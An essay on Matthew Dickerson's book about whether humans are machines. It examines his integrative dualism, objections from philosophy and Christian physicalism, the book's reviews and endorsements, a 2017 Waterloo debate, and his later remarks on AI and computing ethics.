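*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes a five-page paper that the AI company Anthropic posted on December 2, 2026, signed by its model Claude. The paper settles the decades-old question of whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Roughly, the operator is a rule for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional space, and the question is whether that space must always contain a smaller one, larger than a single point, whose points the rule never moves out. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an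 operator with no such subspace. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

If reasoning means producing steps that logically follow from one another, computers can reason, sometimes where mathematicians have failed. Nobody had programmed the counterexample into the model. Dickerson could point out that the chips were still executing instructions, but a mathematician's neurons are also obeying the laws of chemistry, and he doesn't conclude from this that mathematicians can't reason.

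Dickerson would more likely say that the model produced a proof without understanding it. Searle's Chinese Room is the famous argument for this distinction. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book for matching symbols to send out replies so good that the people outside think he is fluent. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding. Pashby, a visiting philosopher at Dickerson's college, argues that recent language models should make people doubt that conclusion. The models learn patterns from enormous amounts of real language instead of following a rule book, and he thinks they can be said to understand English.

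Dickerson is right that a proof, however good, doesn't settle whether its author understood it. But this also undermines what he said at Corban, because if ChatGPT's successes can't show that computers reason, the blind obedience of simpler programs can't show that they don't. It also raises the question of how we know that anyone understands anything. A teacher decides that a student understands a proof when the student can explain it, spot a broken step and adapt it to a new problem. If a machine could do all this and still not understand, Dickerson would have to say what the student has that the machine lacks. He could say that the teacher knows from her own case what understanding is like, and that the student is the same kind of being. That is a reasonable answer, but it is a better argument for caution about machines than for the claim that no machine could ever reason.

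### Integrative dualism

Dickerson thinks the student has a spirit. He describes body and spirit as "metaphysically distinct from each other, and yet intimately related" (p. 189, quoted in Kreider). The Middlebury course description credits the term "integrative dualism" to Charles Taliaferro, who wrote the book's foreword.

Dickerson distinguishes his view from three others (p. 199):

- **Cartesian dualism** makes the mind a substance that thinks and the body a substance that takes up space, and each could exist without the other.
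- **The "ghost in the machine"** is the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle's phrase, from 1949. Ryle thought Descartes had made the same kind of mistake as a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries in Oxford and then asks to see the university. On his account, the mind is not a further thing hidden inside the body.
- **Gnosticism** is a name for a group of ancient religious movements. Many Gnostics taught that an inferior or evil power had made the material world and that salvation meant the spirit's escape from it.

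Dickerson's claim that bodies are good clearly separates him from the Gnostics, but less clearly from Descartes, who never said that bodies were bad and who insisted that he was closely joined to his body, not merely in it as a sailor is in a ship. If Dickerson's spirit is a distinct thing that can survive death, his view looks like a form of Cartesian dualism with more emphasis on the union of spirit and body. If it isn't, he needs to say what "metaphysically distinct" means.

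In chapter 7, "A Biblical Defense of Reason and Science", Dickerson argues that people who believe God made them in his image can trust their reason and should value science. According to AI and Faith's review, he holds that the scientific method is ideally suited to the natural part of the cosmos but cannot reach the rest. In *Miracles*, Lewis similarly traced reason to God, writing that each human mind has "its tap-root in an eternal, self-existent, rational Being".

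A biblical defense of reason could explain why reason works, but it can't reassure someone who doubts that it does. Readers of the Bible use reason to interpret it and to decide whether to believe it, and Lewis himself ruled out every attempt to prove reasoning reliable by reasoning. Biblical and evolutionary defenses therefore both assume that reason is reliable before they explain why. Kreider wished for more Scripture in this half of the book, but more of it wouldn't have removed this difficulty.

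Chapter 8, "The Integrated Person", concerns the whole that body and spirit make up. But in the Lutterworth Press introduction, Dickerson divides a person into body, mind and spirit. He describes the spirit as the part that might outlive the body, and the mind as often thought to lie between the other two. This description of the spirit complicates the argument from reason, which, if it works, shows that something about thinking is nonphysical, but not that anything survives death. Lewis denied that he was covertly arguing for an immortal soul. He even allowed that pleasures, fears and hopes might belong entirely to nature, and excluded only reason. Dickerson wants to count joy as spiritual too, so he needs a separate argument for it.

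### How a spirit could move a body

In May 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes to ask how a soul that only thinks can make a body move. Things move other things by pushing them, she reasoned, and pushing requires contact, but Descartes had said that the soul takes up no space. He replied by comparing the soul's action to that of weight, which people think of as moving a stone downward without pushing on its surface. She answered that she would find it easier to believe that the soul was material than that an immaterial thing could move a body.

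The same question applies to integrative dualism, and calling the relation between spirit and body intimate doesn't answer it. Dualists often reply that causes are mysterious everywhere. Newton couldn't explain how the sun pulls on the earth, for example, yet people were right to believe him. But astronomers could use Newton's law to predict where the planets would be, and nobody has a comparable law for a spirit's effects on a brain. Still, Rickabaugh and Moreland defend substance dualism at book length in *The Substance of Consciousness* and contend that the case against it is getting weaker, so Dickerson is not alone in thinking dualism can survive the problem.

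An immaterial spirit would also conflict with causal closure. If a spirit makes a woman raise her arm, something happens in her brain that physical causes alone would not have brought about. Lewis cheerfully accepted this consequence. He pictured nature as pock-marked with little openings, at each of which a reason "can do things to her". Dickerson also accepts the consequence, because he regards closure as a philosophical assumption and not a scientific finding.

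Experiments could count for or against closure, even though none could prove it for every event in the universe. If neuroscientists kept finding that neurons fired without sufficient physical cause whenever people made decisions, and did so more often than chance allowed, Dickerson would have excellent evidence for a spirit. His view would become harder to defend if they traced more and more decisions from beginning to end and found no gap. Nobody has come close to tracing a whole decision this way, because brains are so complicated. But either result would bear on whether humans are machines, so Dickerson can't believe that the spirit moves the body and also call neuroscience irrelevant to that question.

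### Christians without souls

Some Christians think their religion doesn't need the immaterial spirit that Dickerson defends. In *I Cerebrate Myself* (Books & Culture, 1999), Nancey Murphy, a philosopher at Fuller Theological Seminary, admits that most Christians since Augustine have believed in a separate soul. But she argues that the Hebrew Bible usually treats a human as a single physical being, that the New Testament writers describe people in various ways without teaching dualism, and that the original Christian hope was for the resurrection of the body. She also says that people's moral value comes from God's having created them and chosen to be in relationship with them, not from an immortal part. Van Inwagen, another Christian, also thinks that people are wholly material, though his argument against compatibilism would otherwise make him an ally of Dickerson's.

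Murphy believes in God, so she is not a naturalist, but she holds that humans are purely physical. Dickerson treats naturalism and physicalism as almost the same, which makes her position easy to overlook. Her position matters to his case because she can also affirm much of what he wants from integrative dualism, including the goodness of bodies and the value of people who are useless to society.

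Dickerson could challenge Murphy on the resurrection. If a woman dies completely and God later makes a body with all her memories, it isn't clear why that person would be her and not a copy. Kurzweil faces the same question about uploading. A spirit that lasted from one life to the next would give Dickerson an answer, but Murphy would need a different one.

She also acknowledges the problem of explaining how, if all human judgments are brain processes, reasons and not "blind laws of nature" can govern them. She thinks physicalists can solve it if they stop trying to reduce everything about the mind to the behavior of its smallest parts, and that Christians have a big stake in whether they succeed.

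## How the book was reviewed and used

At least six people have reviewed Dickerson's book, four of them in journals of theology or Lewis studies. Searches turn up no reviews in general newspapers, philosophy journals or independent Christian magazines. Philosophy journals rarely review popular introductions from religious publishers, so the lack of reviews there is only weak evidence about the quality of his arguments. Most of the objections to those arguments come from philosophers who were not writing about him.

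### The reviews

The first review appeared in the book-trade magazine Publishers Weekly on March 14, 2011, two months before the book was published. The unsigned notice has fewer than 150 words and mostly lists what Dickerson discusses, including Kurzweil, the thinkers of the Enlightenment, Tolkien and Skinner. The reviewer finds much in the book that reconciles reason with faith, calls it "complex, thoughtful" and recommends it to people curious about "where computers are taking modern society". Those people may be disappointed, because Dickerson is less interested in forecasting than in attacking the view of humans behind Kurzweil's forecasts. The notice does not mention the book's discussion of free will or Dickerson's dualism.

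Glenn Kreider, a former pastor, reviewed the book for theologians and pastors in the January issue of *Bibliotheca Sacra*, the journal of Dallas Theological Seminary (DeMoss, 2013, *Book Reviews*). He calls it helpful for understanding physicalism and the current debate about mind and body. He also highlights Dickerson's claim that the body is good, which he thinks separates integrative dualism from other kinds of dualism.

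Kreider mostly summarizes the book, and mostly from its introduction. Seven of his eleven page references are to pages before chapter 1 and the next is to p. 117, so he quotes nothing from the chapters on creativity, heroism and ecology. He doesn't say whether any of the arguments succeed. His praise for the account of physicalism is debatable. Kurzweil is the only physicalist he names, and someone who learned about physicalism from Dickerson could easily miss that many physicalists believe in free will.

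Kreider's one complaint is about the second half, where he expects many readers to wish that Dickerson had drawn more on the Bible and the Christian tradition and built a theological framework from them. This is a serious criticism, because a pastor doesn't need arguments against atheism but might well wonder whether the Bible teaches that people have immaterial spirits. Nancey Murphy argues that it doesn't, and to answer her Dickerson would have to go through the biblical passages himself rather than quote Tolkien and Lewis.

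The third review, unsigned and undated, comes from AI and Faith and is very favorable. According to AI and Faith's *Matthew Dickerson*, Dickerson has advised the organization since October 2019, so the outlet is not disinterested. The reviewer calls free will "the great achilles heel of physicalists" and thinks Dickerson demonstrates this ably. The reviewer also predicts an unpleasant surprise for secular people who gave up God without noticing that they had lost free will as well. The review doesn't mention compatibilists, who would disagree that these people had lost it.

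The reviewer also simplifies Dickerson's argument by calling determinism a "close corollary" of physicalism and leaving out his separate point about chance. Without that point, the argument fails against the many physicalists who accept quantum randomness.

The reviewer ends by asking why anyone would prefer a universe in which free will and creativity are unexplained "bugs" to one in which God intended them. This goes further than Dickerson, who said he would not argue from evidence for or against God. The reviewer's idea is that a purely deterministic universe would be unlikely to produce creatures who believe, deeply and falsely, in their own freedom. But evolution might well produce creatures that treat several options as open while they decide, and some of them might come to believe in free will. The reviewer needs to explain why that belief would be surprising in a world without God,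 but doesn't.

The reviewer also equates integrative dualism with the historic Christian, Jewish and Muslim understanding of life. This makes the position seem less controversial among believers than it is, since Christians such as Murphy reject it. The review does not mention Tolkien or Lewis, so its readers get little idea of how Dickerson argues in the second half of the book.

Three more reviews appeared in academic journals. Steve Nolan reviewed the book for *Reviews in Religion and Theology* in 2013, and Visala (2014) reviewed it for *Sehnsucht*, a journal of C. S. Lewis studies. In 2018 *Reviews in Religion and Theology* published a second review, of the Lutterworth edition. The library record for that review does not name its author.

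### Endorsements

All three statements under "Endorsements and Reviews" on Lutterworth's page for Dickerson are promotional endorsements, not reviews. A Calvin University entry for Dickerson has two more endorsements.

The most emphatic praise comes from Peter Kreeft, a philosopher at Boston College, who ranks the book above 99 percent of its rivals and calls it "clearer, fairer, more helpful, and more reliable". C. Stephen Evans, a philosopher at Baylor, calls it a model of interdisciplinary inquiry. Derek Schuurman, a computer scientist then at Redeemer University College, says it is "simply the best book I have found" on its topic. J. P. Moreland of Biola likes that Dickerson presents a specific dualist alternative and works out its implications. Charles Taliaferro finds the book accessible and rigorous.

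Moreland and Taliaferro know the philosophy of mind well, so their approval is some evidence that Dickerson has not made an elementary mistake. But both are dualists, and Dickerson took the name "integrative dualism" from Taliaferro, so a physicalist's praise would have been more informative. Kreeft's description of the book as "fairer" is also hard to accept, because the book gives compatibilism so little attention.

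Taliaferro goes further in his foreword for Lutterworth Press. He cites Kant, who compared people with only one way of studying human nature to the one-eyed Cyclops, and credits Dickerson with "virtual 360-degree vision". He also writes that Dickerson knows the natural and social sciences "inside and out", though Dickerson told AI and Faith that he lacks expertise in AI and formal training in ethics. Taliaferro ends by recommending all of Dickerson's books and lectures, so the foreword is better evidence of his admiration for Dickerson than of the strength of this book's arguments.

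The website of Ray Kurzweil, Dickerson's main opponent, lists the book under "good books". The listing is promotional copy credited to Amazon, and Kurzweil adds no opinion of his own. It shows at most that someone at the site was willing to advertise a critic. Searches turn up no reply by Kurzweil to the book.

### Calvin and Waterloo

Calvin University, a Christian university in Michigan, includes the 2016 edition in a long list of resources on computing and Christianity, which is the clearest sign of later academic interest in the book. The list also includes Neil Postman's *Technopoly*, Nicholas Carr's *The Shallows* and Jacques Ellul's *The Technological Society*. Those writers are mainly concerned with what technology does to people's minds and societies, while Dickerson asks what a person is, so his book could be a useful companion to theirs in a course.

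Calvin's separate entry for the book, in a collection of resources on faith and technology, consists of the publisher's description and the endorsements. These include the phrase from Publishers Weekly, which seems like stronger praise there than in the original notice. Schuurman, who had endorsed the book, later joined the Calvin faculty, which may have helped get the book listed. Neither page indicates that any course requires the book.

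In September 2017 Dickerson debated the question "Is the Mind a Machine?" with Jeff Orchard, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. The debate was a Veritas Forum, one of a series of public events at universities on religion and other large questions. McEwan announced it in *Is the Mind a Machine?* as a free public lecture offering "A Christian & Naturalistic Perspective", with Orchard on the naturalistic side. Christian groups, including the Canadian Scientific and Christian Affiliation and the Christian Reformed campus ministry, hosted the event.

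Orchard was well qualified to challenge Dickerson. He studies how neurons allow the brain to compute, including how people's expectations influence what they perceive. For example, he would want to know how a network of neurons could use the rest of a sentence to fill in the missing sound when someone hears a muffled word on a bad phone line. Dickerson could accept any answer Orchard found and still deny that the whole person is a network of neurons. He thinks neuroscience can't settle that question, so the two disagreed partly about what would count as evidence.

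The date of the debate is uncertain. Orchard says in the University of Waterloo's *Debate* (2017) that it took place on September 28. But McEwan announced that Dickerson would lecture on Tolkien "earlier on Sep 20", which suggests that both events were on September 20. Orchard's date is better supported because he took part and states it outright, but he posted his note on September 28 and may have given the date of the post by mistake. Searches turn up no recording, and neither page includes an account of what the two men said.

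### Dickerson on the uses of AI

Dickerson discussed AI again in his interview with AI and Faith, which took place after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He said he wanted to hear other people's views on the ethics of AI, but his own interest was in the environmental harm that computing causes. Building computers requires mined metals, running them takes electricity, and discarded machines become waste. Dickerson said AI makes all three problems worse because it relies on so much data. He also said computer scientists rarely discuss these problems, and many become very uncomfortable when someone raises them.

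Dickerson had also worried about the environment in the book, but there he feared that people who thought of themselves as software would stop caring about the earth. In the interview he was talking about the damage computers do whatever their owners believe, for example when people buy a new laptop every year. This concern also fits his scientific work better. According to McEwan, he was helping to build a computer model of killer whales in southeast Alaska that simulates individual animals to show how the group behaves.

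Dickerson also told AI and Faith that he had been adding more material on ethics and responsible computing to his undergraduate classes, partly because of his involvement with the organization. He wants his students to think carefully about which technologies they help develop, rather than choosing work only for its pay or availability. A student choosing between two software jobs, for example, should ask how each company's product will affect its users.

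Dickerson's only comment on ChatGPT itself was that his college would face many ethical questions about how to use it in the classroom. *Middlebury meets ChatGPT* (2023), in The Middlebury Campus, reported that the college had left the rules to individual professors. Some banned it, and others asked students to say when they had used it. Ananya Das, a colleague of Dickerson's in computer science, was considering how to bring it into her AI course. *Professors adapt to AI in the classroom* (2025), in the same newspaper, reported that by October 2025 many professors had changed their syllabi to allow AI for particular purposes.

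One of the professors in the 2023 article, the political scientist Sebnem Gumuscu, said a sample of ChatGPT's writing was well structured but "superficial, boring, not creative" and clearly not human. Dickerson would probably agree that ChatGPT isn't creative, but he denies that examples like this can settle the matter. He therefore can't count a chatbot's dull writing as evidence for his view, though better writing by later systems wouldn't count against it either.

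Searches turn up no statement by Dickerson on AI from 2025 or 2026. His remarks in the interview differ in kind from the book, which is about what humans are and hardly about how they should use computers. He sees a connection, though, because he thinks people can't answer ethical questions without values they already hold, whether from religion, culture or somewhere else. A Christian might object to dumping old computers because God made the land, and a physicalist because the metals poison people who live nearby, but both could agree to keep their laptops longer.
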